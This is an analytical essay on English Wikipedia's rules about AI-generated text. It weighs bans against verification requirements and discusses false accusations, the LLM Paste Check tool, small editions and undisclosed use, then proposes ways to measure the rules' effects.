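The main argument for strict rules is that machine-written text often fails verification. Sage Ross said at Wiki Education's panel that connecting a particular claim to a particular source is "where AI usually completely breaks down". That is a good reason to distrust unedited chatbot text but a weaker reason to exclude text that somebody has carefully checked, and a ban on generated content excludes both. Supporters of a ban can reply that reviewers can't see which drafters were careful, and that everyone would claim an exception for careful people.

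Such rules may harm people who wrote their own text. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion on a forum about running online communities, an editor with 16 years' experience says they were wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article they had mostly written. The editor complained to English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which settles serious conduct disputes, and to the Wikimedia Foundation, and reports that both rejected the complaints. This is one side of an unresolved dispute, and it doesn't show how common such accusations are. The process was understandably unpleasant, though, because someone who didn't use a model has almost no way to prove it.

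A verification rule is fairer than a ban to an editor wrongly accused of using AI. The editor may not be able to prove that they wrote a paragraph, but they can usually find the sources they used. Sound text can still be restored after speedy deletion or presumptive removal, although a blocked editor would need someone else to check it.

Newcomers are also more likely to break the rules without meaning to. They tend not to know the guidelines, and those who write awkward English have the most to gain from a model's help. Wikipedia's cleanup guide therefore advises editors to talk to a suspected AI user first, and to ask when they aren't sure. Software now gives some of this advice before anyone complains. On 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia turned on LLM Paste Check by default, as 林 describes. It warns people using VisualEditor when they paste in a sufficiently long passage with hidden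 information showing that it came from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. They can remove the passage or keep it, but are asked for a reason if they keep it. The check can't catch text that arrives without that information, but its warning reaches inexperienced editors when it is most useful.

Copying the English rules could harm small editions. Some of these editions rely on translation for much of their content, and a ban that did not exempt translation would leave readers with fewer articles. But small editions also have the fewest people to repair bad translations, and Greenlandic Wikipedia's closure is a reason to doubt that more text is always better. A limit on each person's unreviewed pages would suit these editions better than a ban or no rule, if enough people can read the language to review the pages.

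Undisclosed use is probably the most serious problem for any ban. The failed proposal would have required drafters to disclose the model they used, so reviewers would have known where to look first. Under the present rules, admitting to generated text gives others grounds to remove it, so drafters have a reason not to disclose it. Editors will find it easiest to remove text from people who are honest or careless, and may miss text from those who hide their methods well. The present rules may have changed little in practice, since most people who pasted from a chatbot never disclosed it.

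### Whether the rules have worked

There is little direct evidence of the rules' effects. Detected machine drafting fell slightly in early 2026, after the November guideline but mostly before the March ban, so the ban can explain little of the fall. The list of unreviewed science and technology articles also shrank over the winter, but its later count dates from five days after the March vote, too soon for the ban to have had much effect.

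Morgenstern and colleagues' count of warning banners is no better a measure, because an increase could mean either that people were adding more machine text or that editors were looking harder for it. The growing share of banners that point to the AI noticeboard does suggest a change in how editors work, perhaps that they more often investigate a person's whole record instead of single passages.

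A fall in detected AI text would not prove that articles had become more accurate. If the rules drove away people who used models carefully, the amount of machine text could fall while the share of unsupported claims in the remaining machine text rose. To test the effect on accuracy, reviewers would need to check claims against their sources in random samples of new text from before and after March 2026, without knowing when the text was added or whether a detector had flagged it. Even a clear improvement might be due to better models rather than the rules.

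The loss of sound text through presumptive removal would be easier to measure. Reviewers could check every claim in a random sample of 100 additions that editors had removed this way. At an hour each, this would take 100 hours and show what share had been sound, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.
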